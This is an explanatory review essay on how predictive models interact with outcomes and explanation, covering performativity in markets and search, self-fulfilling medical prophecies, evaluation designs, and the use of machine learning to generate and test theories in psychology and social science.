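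In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how options traders adopted the Black-Scholes formula. When the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973, prices often differed considerably from the formula's values. Traders began to carry printed sheets of these values, some of them sold by Fischer Black, and over the following years prices moved closer to them. MacKenzie argues that the formula's use helped to make it accurate. Trading also became cheaper over the period, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions, so the formula's use was not the only reason the fit improved.

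The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. According to the formula, options on the same share with the same end date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price. After the crash, options that protected against a large fall became and remained much more expensive than a single volatility would imply. MacKenzie suggests that the theory may have contributed to its own failure. Many funds used a strategy derived from it, portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell, and this selling may have deepened the crash. If so, a test in 1986 would have found the formula accurate without revealing that its accuracy depended partly on how traders used it.

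### Reordering search results

MacKenzie could not compare his market with one in which traders lacked the formula. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) could make a direct comparison because they could randomise the order of search results. A search engine's ranking is in effect a forecast of what people will find useful, and it also affects what they click on.

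Researchers built a browser extension that randomly chose an arrangement for each new Google or Bing search, sometimes swapping results or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in the normal order, 24% when moved to second place, and about 16% when moved to third. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, a lower position combined with the presence of boxes and advertisements reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

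Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would therefore find support for several orders, each close to performatively stable. However, Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than other results did in that position, so Google's order was not arbitrary.

The estimates assume that a changed page does not affect how someone behaves in later searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made only small changes for this reason, and early testers did not seem to notice them. The team had contacted the volunteers personally, so other users might respond differently. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in its case against Google's shopping service. The experiment puts a lower limit on Google's performative power over clicks, but it does not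 show whether people trust the ranking or just don't read far down the page.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Medical models often guide decisions about who gets treatment, and a good score after deployment can hide harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

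Suppose that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with a slow-growing one. The model learns from a period when everyone received treatment, and the hospital then withholds it from anyone with less than a 60% chance of surviving six months:

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Deaths among the 200 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
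| Before: all patients treated | 80% | 50% | 70 | 0.66 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 80% | 30% | 90 | 0.75 |

The policy causes 20 extra deaths, and the model's AUC rises because the patients it predicted would die now die more often. The forecasts were correct under the old treatment policy, but the hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from radiotherapy.

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose the same survival rates of 80% and 50% came from a period without treatment, and a new drug raises the lower rate to 75%. Giving it to the high-risk patients would prevent 25 deaths and reduce the AUC from 0.66 to 0.54. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar contrast between forecasts of death that lead doctors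 to withdraw life support and forecasts of readmission that prompt preventive care.

In both examples, a calibration check would show that something had changed. The radiotherapy model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it has left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that stayed calibrated would therefore have had no effect on outcomes, although hospitals usually take continued calibration as a good sign.

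The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic, an unchanged mix of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Poor calibration doesn't show whether a model has helped or harmed patients, and retraining would hide the evidence altogether. The retrained radiotherapy model would forecast 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that forecast would be exactly right as long as the hospital withheld treatment from them.

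### Separating a forecast's effect from its accuracy

The most reliable way to separate a forecast's accuracy from the effect of showing it is to randomise who sees it. Researchers calculate a forecast for everyone but reveal it in only some schools or hospitals. Suppose pupils are forecast to have a 60% chance of graduating. If 60% graduate in schools where the forecast was withheld and 66% in schools where it was revealed, the forecast was accurate and showing it raised graduation by 6 points. Someone with data only from the schools where it was revealed would think the forecast was 6 points too low.

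This comparison assumes that a forecast shown in one place does not affect people elsewhere. A doctor who has learned from a model's forecasts may treat other patients differently, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising by care-giver rather than by patient. The result also depends on how people use the forecast, and may change if they later get more money or better treatments.

When a trial is impossible, a cut-off in the score can sometimes take its place, as in Wisconsin. If c is the cut-off and a score s below it triggers a warning, the effect of the warning is

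τ = E(Y | s just below c) − E(Y | s just above c)

This assumes that the average outcome would have changed smoothly around c without the warning. The assumption fails if staff can move a pupil's score across c, or if another programme uses the same cut-off. Even a valid estimate applies only to people near c, who may respond differently from those at the greatest risk.

A third approach is to record every forecast and include it as a predictor of the outcome, along with the information used to make it. Perdomo and colleagues tried this with the Wisconsin scores and again could not rule out that the scores had no effect. As with the bank's loan records, it is hard to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the information behind it, because people with the same characteristics usually get the same forecast.

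To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers must find people with the same characteristics who received different forecasts, or assume a particular form for the effect. Retraining the model each year could provide usable differences in forecasts if nothing else that affected the outcome changed between years. Researchers must also have measured everything that influenced both the forecast and the outcome. Comparing outcomes before and after a model was introduced gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

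### The dispute over predictive optimization

Few developers provide evidence of this kind. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) study "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about the person based on that prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They argue that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

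A good prediction may lead to a bad decision. For example, a court may set higher bail for a defendant it expects to reoffend, and the higher bail may make reoffending more likely. Developers also often predict a poor substitute for what they care about. One American health programme used medical costs to represent medical need, although people with poor access to care incur lower costs than others who are equally ill. Models are also used on populations unlike those they were trained on, and many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.

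The other three flaws are unequal performance across groups, incentives to game the system, and no way to challenge decisions. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, who had little chance to correct its errors. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues say that a proper appeals process would use up much of the time and money that automation is supposed to save.

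Defenders of prediction reply that the alternative is usually a human decision with many of the same flaws. Judges also have to guess who will reoffend, and their reasons can be just as hard to challenge. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions and estimated that following an algorithm's ranking of defendants could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people. But that estimate comes from a simulation based on past cases, so it doesn't show how judges would have used the ranking.

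In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (2025) randomised whether child-protection workers saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Access to the score reduced children's hospitalisations for injury by about 29%. The workers did not simply follow the score, and they became more likely to investigate children with low scores. The score seems to have helped them concentrate on other information in the reports. Neither a test of the score's accuracy nor a simulation in which workers obeyed it could have predicted that benefit.

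The trial is evidence against rejecting every such system, but it supports the demand that developers justify theirs. How much justification they owe should probably depend on the decision. A school that uses a weak forecast to offer tutoring wastes some money on pupils who don't need it, while a court that uses one to detain people takes away their freedom. In either case, developers need to compare decisions made with the forecast to those people would make without it, and an AUC alone doesn't provide that comparison.

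## Using predictive models to find and test explanations

Researchers can also use forecasts to look for and test explanations. A theory that explains past outcomes should usually imply something about new ones, and checking those implications can expose an explanation that only sounds right.

### Explanations that fit either result

In *Common Sense and Sociological Explanations* (2014), Duncan Watts argued that sociologists often accept an explanation because they can imagine acting the same way themselves. Such an explanation can satisfy common sense and still predict nothing. Watts's book *Everything Is Obvious* (2011) describes Paul Lazarsfeld's 1949 review of a study of American soldiers in the Second World War. Lazarsfeld first reported that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities, which seemed obvious because rural men were used to hardship. He then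 revealed that the study had found the opposite, which seems just as obvious, since city men were used to crowds and to taking orders.

For Watts, an explanation could pass the test of prediction by predicting future events, the result of an experiment, or outcomes in data that nobody had used to develop it. Hofman and colleagues, including Watts, add that people use "understanding" to mean both the feeling of having made sense of something and success in predicting it, and that either can occur without the other.

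Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made a similar case for psychology in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017). They thought that psychologists had built intricate theories that predicted behaviour poorly, and they treated the search for significant results as a form of overfitting. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated predictors, none of them really associated with the outcome, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant at the 5% level. In a fresh sample, that predictor has only a 5% chance of being significant again.

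Holdout data stop being a reliable test if researchers keep reusing them, because the researchers will eventually pick a model that fits those data by chance. Hofman and colleagues recommend splitting a large dataset into three parts. Researchers fit their models on the first part, choose among them on the second, and use the third only once, to score the chosen model.

### Significant causes of civil war

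Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, examined two of the most influential statistical models of why civil wars begin. They compared each variable's statistical significance with its contribution to the forecasts, and found that some significant variables added almost nothing to them. One of the models, by James Fearon and David Laitin, gave none of the 107 outbreaks of war in its data a probability above 50%. That threshold is a harsh standard for such a rare event, but Ward and colleagues were mainly worried that governments would set their priorities by significance alone.

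Defenders of the original models can reply that a true cause need not improve a forecast, especially if it is rare. Suppose oil discoveries double a country's risk of war but come before only one war in ten. In a large dataset, that effect could be statistically significant, but a forecast based only on discoveries would have an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than random guessing.

Weak forecasts therefore do not refute the causal claims in these models, though they are evidence against treating the significant variables as the main reasons wars begin. Statistical significance does not establish the claims either, because the data are observational and an oil discovery could coincide with other causes of war.

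*Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward et al., 2013) went further and called prediction one "gold standard" for developing models of conflict. Its model forecast conflict month by month, up to six months ahead, about as accurately as it reproduced the previous ten years. This suggests that the model did not overfit the past, though it does not show which of the model's variables were causes. *Not so average after all* (Radean and Beger, 2025) responds to the same warning about policy differently. An average effect may describe few individual countries well, so the paper advises researchers to report the estimated effect for every case.

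Forecasts can also suggest new explanations. Blair, Blattman and Hartman, in *Predicting Local Violence*, used surveys of 242 Liberian communities to forecast outbreaks of violence and found that power-sharing with minority groups was among the strongest predictors of more violence. Power-sharing may provoke resentment, or communities may adopt it because they are already tense. The forecast cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers might have missed the relationship without it.

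### Learning from avoidable errors

Researchers have long improved theories by examining their largest errors, but in a very large dataset many of those errors are noise. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes comparing the theory with an accurate black-box model instead. Researchers look for outcomes that the black box predicts and the theory does not. The "regret" in the title refers to these errors, which a better theory could have avoided.

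Let f(x) be the true average response to situation x, g(x) the theory's prediction and f̂(x) the black box's prediction. The observed response is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². The theory's average squared distance from the data is

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

and its average squared distance from the black box is

E(f̂ − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E(f̂ − f)²

Researchers want to know the theory's true error, f − g. The black box gives a better estimate of it than the data do when the last two terms of the second equation sum to less than σ². Nobody can calculate those terms without knowing f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the condition held once the black box predicted better than the theory.

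They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. They used 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value, with penalties for swerving the car and for crossing illegally.

One of the theory's largest errors came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The theory had predicted 11.5% and a neural network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of participants chose to kill the people, so the record for this dilemma was probably wrong. Changing the theory to match it would have made the theory worse.

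The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more useful. They involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where the theory's penalties outweighed the difference in value between the two. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, then looked for the next pattern. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy on held-out decisions rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's, and people could still read every part of the theory.

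Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the new patterns in preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their predictions before collecting the data. In one, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human. Participants saved the human 11 to 28 percentage points less often when that human was a criminal. Because the experimenters controlled who was in the road, this shows that calling someone a criminal affects the choice, but it doesn't show why. The researchers think that participants excluded criminals from the protection they gave other humans, but a wish to punish would also reduce the number saved.

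### Revising a theory with Centaur

Training a black box usually requires a very large experiment. Centaur, a network that predicts choices in psychological experiments, made it possible to apply the method to a dataset with fewer than 100 participants. The participants chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts approved. When an expert approved only one product, it was the better one 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert.

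A language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the choices and suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The team scored this rule with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable numbers and L is the probability that the model gives to all of a person's choices. Lower is better. The rule scored 181.7, which beat three established strategies but was far behind Centaur's 72.5.

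The team then inspected the ten choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage over the rule. They found that people sometimes chose the product with fewer approvals because a better expert had approved it. So they replaced the tie-break with an average of two sets of weights:

weights = s × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − s) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

Under the first set, the best expert who distinguishes between the products decides. The second counts all approvals equally, and s measures how strongly a person favours the first set over the second. If the first and fourth experts approve product A, and the second, third and fourth approve product B, the model favours A only when s is above 0.8. The model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and the model fits on one line.

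The revision came from the same dataset used to score it, so the model still needed to be tested on new people. Even a good score on that test would not show that people average the experts' ratings in this way, since someone who switched between two rules could make similar choices.

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used another language model to search for patterns in the theory's avoidable errors and rewrite its computer code accordingly. Starting from three different strategies, the system reached an average AIC of 80.7 after five rounds, and its best model also scored 71.7. This is faster than what they call the "method of staring" at errors until a pattern appears. But because the search uses Centaur as its standard, it is unlikely to discover a regularity that Centaur doesn't capture.

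A more recent system avoids this limit by running its own experiments. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that write competing theories as programs, design experiments on which the theories disagree, recruit people online and replace the weaker theory. In ten experiments with 250 people, the system arrived at a model much like the Centaur team's, in which each expert's weight is vᵏ, where v is the expert's reliability. At k = 0 all experts count equally, and at k = 20 the most reliable one outweighs the other three together. This model had a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.048 for a rival theory in which people switch between strategies.

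The system's next analysis, of ratings on a numerical scale, produced the hypothesis that people care less about an extra point when a rating is already high. Jagadish and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study with new participants. For example, product A might have ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B ratings of 0, 5, 2 and 2. Each product leads by one point on one rating, but A's lead is at the low end of the scale. In such pairs, participants chose the product with the low-end lead 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 62%). The evidence was weaker for a second prediction, that the same differences would matter less when all the ratings were higher. That effect was 2.9 percentage points, and its confidence interval just included zero.

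The study confirmed a new pattern but did not establish its explanation. The system's other surviving theory, in which people only check whether each rating reaches some threshold, had fitted the earlier experiments equally well. With a threshold of 1, that theory also predicts a preference for product A in the example, because B's rating of 0 fails and every other rating passes. The preregistered comparisons did not include this theory.

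### Networks that obey a theory

Researchers can also build a theory's assumptions into a neural network and see how much accuracy it loses. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) did this for choices between gambles. Its dataset covers decisions on 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

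Many theories of risky choice give a gamble the value

V = Σ u(xᵢ)w(pᵢ)

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ its probability, u how people value payoffs and w how they weigh probabilities. In expected utility theory, w(p) = p. If u is the square root, a 50% chance of 100 is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, while a certain 40 is worth about 6.3, so a person would take the 40. Prospect theory lets w vary too. Economists usually choose a formula for each curve, but Peterson and colleagues let a network learn the curve's shape and kept the rest of the theory fixed.

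The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred.

| What the model allows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Any curve for payoffs (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Any curves for payoffs and probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two payoff curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |

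The first two models assume that people value each gamble separately. Dropping that assumption brought the largest improvement, which suggests that how people value a gamble depends on the alternative. A single unconstrained network would have shown that existing theories could be better, but not which assumption was wrong.

Peterson and colleagues then looked at where the unconstrained network did better than the simpler theories. Two kinds of problem stood out, those where one gamble was better in every respect and those that set a likely loss against high uncertainty. This led them to the mixture in the last row, in which the features of both gambles determine how much weight each curve gets. The mixture kept most of the unconstrained network's accuracy and needed less data.

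The size of the dataset also affected which older theory predicted better. With samples as small as those in earlier studies, a popular revision of prospect theory predicted better than the original, but with all the data it did slightly worse.

The core findings held up in a second experiment with 1,000 problems and new participants. Since the researchers set the payoffs and probabilities, the results are good evidence about which features of a gamble affect choices. They don't establish that people really switch between ways of valuing gambles, because the mixture could fit well if its two curves approximate one more complicated process. Testing that would require evidence other than the choices, such as how people divide their attention between the payoffs.

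### A hypothesis drawn from mugshots

Both of these methods start from a theory, but Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, started with mugshots and no theory of what mattered in them. They trained a network to predict which defendants American judges would jail before trial. The mugshot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. By comparison, the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

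Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features studied in earlier psychological research explained little of the network's success in predicting who would be jailed. To find out what else it was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial mugshots that were as alike as possible but had very different predicted chances of jail. Comparing real photographs would have been less useful, because any two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

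Ludwig and Mullainathan might have seen whatever they expected to see in the pairs, so they paid other people to guess which face in each pair the network rated riskier. With feedback, these people learned to guess right nearly 70% of the time, and many said that the lower-risk face looked better groomed. The researchers then generated new pairs that were equal in grooming, and this time people noticed that the lower-risk face was fuller or heavier.

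Other participants rated the real mugshots for grooming and heaviness of face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 percentage points less often than the thinnest-faced. People who worked in criminal justice had not suspected either pattern.

The artificial faces show how a change in appearance affects the network's forecast, which is different from its effect on a judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing causation is beyond the scope of their article, but they took a first step with an experiment. Volunteers acting as judges saw criminal records alongside mugshots that the researchers had randomly altered, and they were more likely to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants. Real judges have more information and experience than the volunteers. A court could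 test the grooming hypothesis directly by offering a random half of defendants a chance to wash and change before their hearing.

### Double machine learning

Predictive models can also help to estimate an effect that researchers already suspect. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, uses them to remove the influence of measured confounders. In the tutoring example, hardship leads to more tutoring and lower grades. A real school would not have a single figure for hardship, but it might have hundreds of variables, W, that together contain the same information. To estimate the effect of tutoring, X, on the final grade, Y, a researcher would:

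1. Split the pupils into groups.
2. Predict each pupil's final grade from W, using a model fitted to the other groups.
3. Predict each pupil's hours of tutoring from W in the same way.
4. Subtract each prediction from the true value, leaving Ỹ for the grade and X̃ for tutoring.
5. Regress Ỹ on X̃, which gives the estimated effect ΣX̃Ỹ / ΣX̃².

The models predict for pupils outside the fitting data so that they don't absorb chance variation that the last step needs. In the original equations, if W captures hardship, U, perfectly, the best prediction of tutoring is U and the best prediction of the grade is −0.5U. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values leaves e, the chance variation in attendance, for tutoring and 0.5e + n for the grade. Regressing the second remainder on the first gives 0.5, the true effect, because the regression compares pupils whose tutoring hours differ for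 reasons unrelated to hardship.

Predicting both variables makes the estimate less sensitive to small errors in the models. If the models capture only 90% of the influence of hardship, the estimate is 0.46. Removing 90% of the direct influence of hardship from the grades, without adjusting the tutoring hours, would give 0.42. If the models capture 95%, the two estimates are 0.49 and 0.46. Halving the share of influence that the models miss cuts the first method's error to about a quarter but only halves the second's.

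The method assumes that W contains enough information to remove all confounding, which predictive accuracy cannot establish. If the school knows nothing about hardship, both predictions are averages and the estimate is −0.3, as in the simple regression. If W includes the mid-year grade, the estimate is zero, as in the regression that included that mediator. A researcher therefore has to choose W by reasoning about causes. The tutoring forecast can even be too accurate. If W predicted everyone's hours exactly, X̃ would be zero for every pupil, leaving no differences to compare.

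An effect is identified when it is "calculable from measured data", in the words of *Melting together prediction and inference*. Double machine learning estimates an effect once causal assumptions have identified it. In a 2021 commentary on Breiman's essay, Judea Pearl described a similar division of labour, in which a causal model determines what to adjust for and an opaque algorithm can then make the predictions.

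### Four kinds of research

Hofman, Watts and several co-authors proposed a broader way to combine the two aims in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They classify research by whether it focuses on particular causes or on outcomes, and by whether it considers a change in conditions. Applied to tutoring, the four kinds are:

| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change |
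|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular features or effects | Descriptive: how do the grades of tutored pupils compare with others'? | Explanatory: how much does an hour of tutoring raise a grade? |
| Focus on outcomes | Predictive: which pupils will fail next year? | Integrative: what grades will pupils get if the school doubles its tutoring? |

Integrative modelling uses causal relationships to try to predict outcomes in situations nobody has yet observed. To predict grades this way, a school needs to know tutoring's average effect, how that effect varies, and what else determines grades. In economics, Todd and Wolpin took this approach when they forecast the effects of a Mexican school programme and tested their forecast against the government's trial.

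According to a summary by Watts's Computational Social Science Lab, such work is still rare. The lab recommends testing models in more than one domain, alternating between predictive and explanatory work, and labelling each study by type. It also suggests that researchers preregister predictive analyses and that those who study causes compete on shared problems, as forecasters often do.

The labels would prevent some confusion, but a model with the wrong mechanism can still forecast accurately under changed conditions. For example, language models that accurately predict the results of survey experiments don't show why the effects occur. Researchers therefore need to choose tests that fit the claim they want to make.

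### Four tests of a forecaster

Suppose that a model forecasts test scores from how much pupils read at home, and that a researcher thinks reading raises scores by building vocabulary. Four tests would support different parts of that claim:

| Test | What passing would show | What failing would show |
|---|---|---|
| New population: forecast scores at schools outside the original data | The association extends to these schools, but reading could still be a proxy. Stability across very different schools, as in invariant causal prediction, would be stronger evidence. | The association depends on local conditions, or the original model was overfitted. Reading could still raise scores. |
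| Changed policy: forecast scores after the government funds school libraries | The association survived this change, but a different policy could still break it. | The policy altered something the forecast relied on, or something else changed at the same time. |
| Randomised intervention: give a random half of pupils extra reading and compare the gain with the model's prediction | Extra reading has about the predicted effect on these pupils, for whatever reason. | The model's coefficient is a poor guide to the effect of this intervention. It may still forecast well when nobody intervenes. |
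| Intermediate steps: measure vocabulary during the trial, then teach vocabulary separately to another random group | If extra reading improves vocabulary, and teaching vocabulary raises scores, the proposed mechanism becomes more plausible. Reading may also work in other ways. | Vocabulary is not the main route, or the researcher measured it badly. Extra reading may still raise scores. |
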